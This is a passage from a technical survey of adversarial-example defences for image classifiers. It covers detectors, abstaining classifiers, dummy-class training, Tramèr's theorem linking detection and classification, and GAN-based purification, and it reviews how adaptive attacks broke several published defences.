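*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed another measure of how unusual an image's surroundings are. It takes the distances r₁ to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, and calculates

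$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The measure is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they tend to be in a space with many dimensions. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, while distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26. Adversarial examples from the attacks then in use had higher values than normal images. The detector computes the measure at each layer of the network and feeds the results to a simple classifier.

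The paper included an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high values to the Carlini-Wagner loss. It never succeeded, even with an unlimited budget. Athalye and colleagues explain that the search got stuck because the gradient gives a direction based on the image's current neighbours. As the image moves, its neighbours change, and the best direction for the old set may be wrong for the new one.

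Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector by making high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. With changes of up to 0.015 per pixel value, these reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of clean images. High values of the measure were therefore a feature of images that had only just crossed the boundary. Athalye and colleagues add that the measure's inventors had meant it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

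Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, likewise found that local intrinsic dimensionality had limits when they varied the confidence of adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was also ineffective against examples made on a different network, so an attacker would not need access to the defended classifier.

### The Odds Are Odd

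Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used noise as a probe. They supposed that an attack fits its changes so tightly to one image that random noise partly undoes them and moves the scores back towards the true class. Their test measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears when noise δ is added. For predicted class y and any other class i, the loss of lead is

$$\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb E_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

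where z stands for the raw scores. If "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points without noise and by 5.5 on average with it, the loss is 0.5, which is probably normal. If a lead of 30 shrinks to 5, the loss is 25, and "dog" is probably the true class. The detector rejects an image when the loss for any class exceeds a threshold for that pair of classes, which the defender sets to keep false alarms at about 1%.

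Roth and colleagues reported that their test detected 99% of PGD examples on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also recovered the correct label for 92% of adversarial images. After trying PGD with averaging over the noise, they said that an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

Tramèr and colleagues found the gap by looking separately at the lead with and without noise. PGD raises the wrong class's score as far as it can, so the lead without noise is abnormally large, and noise removes much of it. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the lead is small and noise easily reverses it. Adding EOT to PGD makes the lead more stable under noise but leaves it abnormally large without noise. The test can detect all three attacks, none of which was designed to produce normal leads.

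Tramèr and colleagues' own attack picked a clean image from another class and changed the input until its scores matched that image's scores. At a budget of 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds, while the original paper had claimed 71.4% detection at that budget for the same type of network. More kinds of noise did worse because each extra check adds false alarms, so the defender has to loosen all the thresholds. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the score matching over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

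Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently built a similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* It copies the average scores, with and without noise, of clean images in the target class. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for two noise strengths, with a generous 5% false alarm rate.

| Attack | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 98.4% |
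| Same, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 69.2% |
| Copying clean images' scores | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The second row shows results for the kind of adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues relied on, and the detector looks fairly good against it. In the last row, the detector rejects adversarial images less often than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by training a small network to recognize the copied scores. It caught 62.7% of the attacks, but only 1.7% once they attacked that network too. After repeated retraining against fresh attacks, it caught 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can rely on these scores, a broad claim given that they tested only one classifier and one detector design. Tramèr and colleagues leave open a possible exception for adversarially trained networks, where their own attack would probably not work well because it is hard to make one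 image's scores match those of another class.

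## Classifiers trained to abstain

Grosse and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for adversarial examples, but it failed partly because all the examples used to train that class came from an older network. Later researchers used the same idea in adversarial training, so the network learned from fresh attacks which inputs to label and which to refuse. The results are harder to interpret than ordinary robust accuracy, because a classifier can also avoid errors by refusing to answer.

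### When a refusal is worth its cost

Chow's rule, from work that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, says when a classifier should refuse. Suppose a right label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so refusing is cheaper when

$$p < 1-c$$

With c = 0.3, the classifier should abstain whenever p is below 0.7. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so the classifier should always answer if c is 0.5 or more.

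The rule works only if the probabilities are right, and an attacker can make them badly wrong. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that refused to classify any image when its confidence was below a threshold. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the paper's attacks made the network give a wrong label with confidence above the threshold for every image.

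### How to score a classifier that can refuse

Abstaining on an attacked image counts as safe, because the user can turn to alternatives such as further medical tests, but abstaining on a clean image counts as an error, like a detector's false alarm. Under this scoring, an attacker who only makes a randomized smoothing classifier abstain has failed.

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) reports two error rates. Clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of images for which some change within the budget makes the classifier give a wrong label instead of abstaining. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) combines the two into a stricter measure, under which an image passes only if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and either labels correctly or abstains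 on every altered version within the budget.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 images:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images labelled correctly | 900 | 380 |
| Clean images refused | 20 | 600 |
| Clean images labelled wrongly | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy on the clean images it answered | 92% | 95% |
| Images for which an attack gets a wrong label accepted | 400 | 100 |
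| Images that pass the strict count | 580 | 300 |

A paper that reported only the fourth and fifth rows would make B look better, with higher accuracy and a quarter as many successful attacks. But B refuses 60% of ordinary images, and A passes the strict count almost twice as often. (The last row assumes that no attack succeeds on an image the classifier refuses when clean.)

### What the attacker now has to achieve

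An attacker facing a classifier that can abstain must push the input across a decision boundary and also keep the classifier from abstaining. If the classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, the attacker needs it to assign a wrong label with high confidence.

Standard PGD does not look for this. It usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true label. Suppose the true label is "cat", the threshold is 60%, and the attacker can reach either of two altered images:

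- The network gives the first one 5% cat, 40% dog, 30% deer and 25% frog. The loss is 3.0, and the classifier refuses the image.
- It gives the second one 20% cat and 80% dog. The loss is only 1.6, but the classifier accepts the image as a dog.

PGD prefers the first image, although only the second is a successful attack. A tester who used PGD unchanged would therefore record a safe refusal and overstate the robustness. The attack by Stutz and colleagues instead maximizes the highest probability of any wrong class:

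$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\,f_k(x+\delta)$$

### CARL and its baseline

Laidlaw and Feizi aimed to minimize clean error plus λ times adversarial error, where a larger λ leads to more refusals. They began with a simple baseline, an adversarially trained network that refuses any image within a distance γ of a decision boundary. To succeed, an attacker has to push the image more than γ past the boundary.

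Let F(r) be the share of clean images that the network either misclassifies or places within r of a boundary. For γ up to the budget ε, they proved that

$$\text{clean error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\epsilon-\gamma)$$

A wider refusal zone therefore lowers the limit on adversarial error but raises clean error. When γ is half the budget, the two expressions are equal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Laidlaw and Feizi's fitted curve for F gives about 36% for both, and they measured 37.1% clean error and 29.2% adversarial error.

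Nobody can calculate the distance to a neural network's boundary exactly, so the baseline has to run an attack on every image it receives, which is slow. Their main method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), gives the network an extra "abstain" output a and needs only one run per image. For an attacked image x̃ with true label y, one version of the training loss is

$$-\log\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_a(\tilde x)\big)$$

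This loss is low if the network puts its probability on the true label, on abstaining, or on a mixture of the two. Training on clean images still uses the ordinary loss, which penalizes abstaining. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CARL is the method that uses the abstention loss.

| Classifier | Clean: right | Clean: refused | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
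| Adversarial training, no refusals | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, refuses within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, refuses within 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL beats the baseline. The advantage is clear on MNIST, where CARL cut adversarial error from 8.0% to 3.8% at the same clean error, but small on CIFAR-10. There, with both refusing about 30% of the time, CARL correctly labelled 5 percentage points more of the clean images than the baseline, but its adversarial error was 7 points higher. However, the comparison puts CARL at a disadvantage because it faced six attacks and the baseline only one.

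These figures also don't show whether refusing helped. Under the strict count, adversarial training without refusals passes 49.1% of images. CARL with λ = 1 passes between 34.2% and 64.2%, depending on how many of the images it refuses when clean are also ones an attacker can exploit. With λ = 1/2, it passes at most 44.8%.

The six attacks were adaptive. Four were versions of PGD with different losses. The most direct loss pushes a wrong class's score above those of both the true class and the abstain class. The other two attacks were adapted from DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest step across the decision boundary. With λ = 1, the best single attack succeeded on 30.1% of images, and at least one of the six succeeded on 35.8%. Each attack succeeded on some images where others failed, so another attack might raise the combined rate.

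During training, attacks that directly maximized the loss often failed to converge, and networks trained against one attack tended to be weak against another. PGD also jumped over the narrow gaps between the "correct" and "abstain" regions where the network gave a wrong label, so Laidlaw and Feizi reduced its step size as it ran.

### ATRO

In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) trained a separate rejection function alongside a two-class classifier, using Chow's costs and minimizing the highest cost an attacker could cause. A refusal incurs the cost c even on an attacked image, so an attacker gains something by forcing one, unlike in CARL. Penalizing such refusals makes sense where they are expensive, for example if each one stops a production line.

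The main image test of ATRO was to tell aeroplanes from everything else in CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks at 8/255, ATRO had an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network that could refuse but had no adversarial training. ATRO refused only 3.8% of the attacked images, so most of the gain probably came from adversarial training, but ATRO was not compared with adversarial training alone on this task. If the test images had CIFAR-10's usual mix of classes, always answering "not an aeroplane" would have given an error rate of only 10%.

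Kato and colleagues also tried simpler models on four small datasets. At the largest budget, 0.1, ATRO rejected no inputs on any of them. On one dataset it mislabelled 55.3% of inputs, the same as a model with no defence. The attack had moved the inputs to where the rejection function accepted them. Attackers exploited the same weakness in detectors added to a finished classifier.

### Becoming less sure as the change grows

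Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence doesn't extend sensibly to larger changes or other kinds of change. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to become less sure as an image moves away from the original. For a change δ, the target probabilities are a mixture of the true label, with weight w, and an even spread over all classes, with weight 1 − w:

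$$w(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

The exponent of ten makes the target confidence fall quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target for the true label is 100% on the clean image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, and barely above 10% when it is half the budget. Half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked, so the network is still trained to be confident on clean images.

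The threshold for refusing is set so that the classifier refuses at most 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. This prevents the excessive refusals of classifier B. The error rates leave out images that the classifier refuses in every version, so they are slightly more lenient than the strict count. On CIFAR-10, with the same threshold rule for both methods, the errors were:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
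| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (the training budget) | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| Up to ten pixels | 72.3% | 23.0% |

The method therefore does worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, but much better on clean images and against some other kinds of attack. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it also did better at the training budget, with an error of 39.1% compared with 48.3% for adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues also tested the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which had an error of 99.0% on CIFAR-10 at 0.03, confirming the earlier break.

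Their adaptive tests were unusually thorough. They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total, most of them maximizing confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most confident result for each image. To improve the search, they accepted a step only if it raised that confidence and otherwise reduced the step size.

Even so, the SVHN result may be too favourable. The error was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% under all the runs together, compared with 52.1% and 56.0% for adversarial training on half-clean batches. Stutz and colleagues take the wider gap to mean that their network is harder to attack, but it could also mean that the attacks kept getting stuck. Their training makes confidence almost flat near the edge of the budget, so gradients there are of little use to an attack, and the best run started from the clean image instead of a random point. More restarts would probably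 raise the error further.

### Dummy classes and the attack on them

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that forcing clean and attacked images of, say, cats into one class is too strict and lowers accuracy on clean images. Their defence, DUCAT, gives every real class its own extra "dummy" class, so attacked cat images can go into "dummy cat" instead. In the main experiments, the training target was 75% cat and 25% dummy cat for a clean cat image, and 100% dummy cat for an attacked one.

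When the network outputs "dummy cat", the defence maps it back to "cat" and returns that as the label. Since a dummy output produces a label rather than a refusal, ordinary robust accuracy is the right score. With a small network on CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%.

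AutoAttack overrates the defence because most of its search tries to push any other output above the true class, and the dummy is the easiest one to raise. Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 4 for dog. The attack has made "cat" lose, but the defence still returns "cat". To succeed, the attacker has to get another class above both. With K real classes, true class y and its dummy y + K, the condition is

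$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i \;>\; \max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})$$

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network but not which dummy class belongs to which real class, and they treated the mapping as a run-time step outside the model. However, a white-box attacker knows the whole defence, and the pairing would be easy to discover anyway. Training teaches the network to assign 25% probability to the cat dummy class when it sees a clean image of a cat, so the second-highest output on a few such images should reveal the pairing.

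In one test in their appendix, PGD aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which steers it away from the true class's dummy. Under this attack, adversarial training kept 73.02% accuracy without dummies and 70.23% with them, so the gain from adding dummies disappeared.

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) published an attack built for this defence in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. It lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is higher:

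$$\alpha\,L(z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

L is a cross-entropy loss on rescaled scores, and c here controls how sharply the weight switches between the two. The table compares robust accuracy at 8/255 with and without dummies. MART and Cons-AT are variants of adversarial training, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes.

| Training | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, DAWA |
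| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Cons-AT, CIFAR-10 | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |

In every row, the network with dummies ends up less robust than the same kind of network without them. In the first row, an apparent gain of 12 points becomes a loss of 17. A chart in Yu and colleagues' paper gives 26.42% instead of 29.52% for that result, which would make the loss slightly bigger.

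The attack needed little computing power. The figures in the last column come from a 1,000-step version that also aimed for particular wrong classes, but a plain 100-step version reached 32.01% in the first case. After three steps, the plain version was already doing better than AutoAttack did with 4,900.

A tester could also have corrected AutoAttack's goal without designing a new attack, by taking the higher of each real class's score and its dummy's score. This turns the network back into an ordinary classifier with K outputs, which AutoAttack can run on. Carlini and Wagner merged classifiers and detectors into one function in much the same way in 2017.

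## How much a reject option can add

Tramèr proved a limit on what a classifier can gain by refusing to answer. If a classifier that can refuse (a "detector") is robust up to a distance ε, it can be turned into one that never refuses and is just as robust up to ε/2. Robustness here is measured by the strict count, which allows refusals only on altered images. The converted classifier would be far too slow to run, but its existence makes many claims about detectors hard to believe.

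### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier handles an input in three steps:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search every input within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an image x that passes the strict count at distance ε, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector refuses x̂, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

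$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\;=\;\epsilon$$

so x′ is also within ε of x, and its label is right too. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least the detector's strict score at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, and it needs no extra training data.

The search makes the procedure slow. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, step 2 covers changes of up to four levels, up or down, in each of 3,072 values. That is about 9^3072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be quick but might not find an accepted input. Any it did find would have the right label.

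Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. A receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, because only five flips turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct up to two by choosing the nearer valid message. In Tramèr's comparison, the clean image is the valid message, the attack is the noise, and the search in step 2 is the decoding.

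### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses an input whenever some other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the attacked image, including the point halfway back to x. That point is only ε/2 from x, which contradicts the classifier's robustness at ε/2.

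This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If that figure is exact, the construction would give a detector that passes 73.71% of images at 16/255, but clean accuracy would fall from 93.68% to 73.71%. Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline approximates this detector.

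### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported a strict score, so he calculated a lower limit by subtracting the clean error, the false alarms and the missed attacks from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a strict score of at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of scored 10% at a distance of 2.

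The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best then available. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9 for a detector they proposed in 2019. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. The table adds five detectors that other researchers also tested.

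| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed strict score | Best classifier at half the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
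| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The word "claimed" partly reflects Tramèr's interpretation. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, but he treated their results as if they covered every attack within the budget. A user would want to read the results that way, though not every author intended them to be read so broadly.

The check can identify implausible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. The detector by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, and adaptive attacks later cut its detection rate to zero.

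RobustBench ranks ℓ2 defences on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, so it has no newer figure to compare with the 30% at 1.45. The ℓ∞ record at 8/255 gives some idea of progress. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reported it as 66.6%, and it had reached 73.71% by April 2026. A similar rise at 1.45 would still leave classifiers far short of 75%.

The claims for two of the other detectors imply classifiers that score 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. The 2026 record is lower than both, even at the easier budget of 8/255. On ImageNet the case has weakened, because the comparison used networks from 2019. Those scored 30% at 5/255, while Bunzel's 30 defended networks average 46.69% at 4/255, so some of the narrower gaps have probably closed.

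### Where proofs replace attacks

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because no later attack can lower their scores. A CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 has a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so the theorem implies that a slow detector can achieve 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast detector in 2021 with a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier achieves 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

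At the same budget of 8/255, the classifier guarantees 33% and the detector 37%, so the option to refuse adds four percentage points.

Tramèr takes the close match as support for his view that, with current techniques, detection works at about twice the distance that classification does. However, the match rests on only two pairs of numbers, and he concedes that the theorem means less for certified defences. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every input in range, so a high score from a slow certified classifier would not be surprising.

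### What the theorem leaves open

A detector's claim could be true even if it implies a record-breaking classifier, because that classifier is too slow for anyone to have built it. Tramèr doubts that computing power is what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the limit is a lack of data. The evidence for this is weaker now than it was in 2022, because the current record network relied on synthetic images, which take computing time to make but require no new photographs.

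Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) have since studied attackers and defenders with limited computing power in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They proved that, for classification in their model, detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent. This equivalence can fail for generative tasks, where a question can have many right answers. They constructed one such task for which a defender can give right answers but, under cryptographic assumptions, provably cannot defend by detection.

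*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a rewritten version of that paper, notes that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to its setting, where inputs can be arbitrary. It also proves that, on another constructed generative task, a defender who computes after seeing the input can beat every fixed model up to a stated size. Tramèr's slow classifier also does its extra work after seeing the input. The result shows that such work can help in principle, but gives little evidence about whether it helps with photographs.

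The proof also needs a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure violates the inequality. Suppose the attacker puts a small patch in one corner and the search then changes a small patch in the opposite corner. A single patch that covers both corners has to cover nearly the whole image, which is far more than the two small patches combined.

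Doubling the distance may be very useful. On the figures available in 2022 and 2023, an ideal detector could have passed about 79% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier. That difference matters where a missed attack does more harm than a refusal, as at a face-recognition gate that can ask for a second form of identification.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, set out to build detectors fast enough for such uses. They rely on the margin q, the gap between a network's top score and the runner-up. Suppose L limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. An attacked image has crossed a decision boundary within the last ε of its journey, so its margin satisfies

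$$q(\hat x)\;\le\;c\,L\,\epsilon$$

where c is a fixed constant. A detector that refuses every input with a margin this small will catch every successful attack within the budget.

For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. The guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack the team tried, and 62% to 82% of those rejections came with a proof.

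Detectors can refuse many clean images along with the attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of clean images, so at most 6.4% of images could pass on the strict count. Adversarial training cut those refusals to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The ImageNet result that looks strongest is 100% detection with 3.6% false alarms, but it used a budget of 0.1. That budget changes each colour value by about a fifteenth of one level when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image.

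### More refusals, fewer right answers

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that some such price is unavoidable if the decision boundary stays where it is. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and score refusals as Laidlaw and Feizi do, as errors only on clean inputs. Suppose the classifier starts refusing in a region A₀, where it used to answer 0, and a region A₁, where it used to answer 1. From their definitions, the two error rates change by

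$$\Delta e_{\text{clean}}=p_0\!\int_{A_0}\! f_0+p_1\!\int_{A_1}\! f_1,\qquad \Delta e_{\text{adv}}=-\,p_0\!\int_{A_1}\!\tilde f_0-p_1\!\int_{A_0}\!\tilde f_1$$

where p is how common each class is, f describes its clean inputs and f̃ its attacked ones. The first change counts right answers that the classifier no longer gives, so it is positive. The second counts wrong answers that it no longer gives, so it is negative.

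One worked example uses a single measurement that follows an exponential distribution, with a rate of 1.5 for one class and 0.5 for the other. The attack shifts the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at 1.1 and no refusals, the classifier gets 31% of clean inputs and 40% of attacked inputs wrong. Refusing everything between 0.6 and 1.6 cuts the error rate on attacked inputs to 24% but raises the rate on clean inputs to 48%, because refusing a clean input counts as an error.

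The theorem assumes the attack stays the same as the classifier refuses more inputs. An attacker who adapts might aim for inputs the classifier still accepts, and then the extra refusals would reduce clean accuracy without any benefit. The theorem also doesn't cover moving the boundary and adding refusals together, which Al Makdah and colleagues leave as an open question.

### Settings where refusing helps more

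Two positive results concern attackers whose changes have no fixed limit, so there is no distance to halve. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any inputs, but the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse. The defender must be able to refuse because some inputs are too unlike the training data to label, and must see the batch because an attacker could otherwise win by finding one mistake and submitting it thousands of times.

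Their algorithm, Rejectron, works by looking for rivals to its own classifier:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with h on more than a small share of the remaining test inputs.

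The argument assumes that the true labelling rule is a classifier of this type. If h were wrong on many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm accepts most ordinary inputs, because every rival gives the same labels as h on the training data and ordinary test inputs resemble that data.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs are each at most about

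$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log_2(2n)}{n}}$$

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 the limit is about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors. For a large neural network, d is far bigger than any usual training set, and the limit exceeds 100%.

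They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one misclassified image and made 3,000 near-copies of it by changing one pixel by up to four levels. A model trained to tell test images from training images could refuse most of the copies but few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which learns when to refuse before seeing the test images, could not defend against the repeated mistakes.

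The approach has done less well on harder image tasks. According to Palumbo and colleagues, it performed poorly with deep networks under a strong attack designed against defences that adapt to the test batch. They went back to small perturbations and combined access to the batch with Tramèr's second construction, refusing inputs whose distance from a decision boundary is within a third of the perturbation budget. Their resulting practical method scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the record was 66.6%. Adversarially trained networks have since reached 73.71% without refusing any inputs or seeing the rest of the test batch.

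*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) allows another kind of unlimited change. The attacker can change the network's features, the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, by any amount but only along a random direction. The paper proves that every classifier that always answers must fail against this attacker. Far from the data, such a classifier assigns no more than half of the space to at least one class. A long enough move in a random direction therefore gives an input of that class the wrong label with a probability of nearly one half.

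A classifier that can refuse to label an input can leave most of that space unlabelled. Their classifier gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a threshold τ, and otherwise refuses. The attacker now has to move the input to within τ of a training example from another class, and in 512 dimensions a random line rarely passes that close to one. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where the classifier first deleted training examples that were closer than τ to an example from another class.

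| Classifier | Clean: wrong | Clean: refused | Wrong under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 3 | 1.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% |

Balcan and colleagues computed the best possible attack exactly, so a better search could not lower these scores under the same rules. The deletions made a large difference, since without them the attack succeeded on 33.4% of images at τ = 2.

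The weak point is the assumption that an attack moves the features in a random direction. A real attacker changes pixels, and can use the network's gradients to choose changes that push the features towards another class.

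## Defense-GAN and cleaning images with a generator

A detector that catches an attack leaves the user without a label. Purification tries to recover the label by using a generative model to remove the attacker's changes, then passing the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known early version, Defense-GAN, uses a GAN. Its approach fails completely if the cleaning works perfectly, but flaws in the cleaning hid this for about a year.

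### How a GAN learns

The generator G of a GAN turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator D outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between the two networks, using one objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\;\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Updates to the discriminator raise this value, and updates to the generator lower it. If the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the value is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.6, the value drops to about −1.02, and the discriminator has to find new differences between real and generated images.

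In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones. But GANs are difficult to train, so Defense-GAN uses a more stable variant called a Wasserstein GAN, which drops the logarithms from the loss and trains on the difference between the average scores of real and generated images.

### Searching for the closest generated image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained the GAN on clean images only. To classify an input x with a classifier f, their defence finds the generated image closest to x and labels that instead:

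$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,\qquad \text{label}=f\big(G(z^*)\big)$$

No formula gives z*, so the defence searches for it:

1. Draw ten random latent codes.
2. From each one, take 200 gradient steps that bring the generated image closer to x.
3. Keep the code whose image ends up closest.
4. Classify that image.

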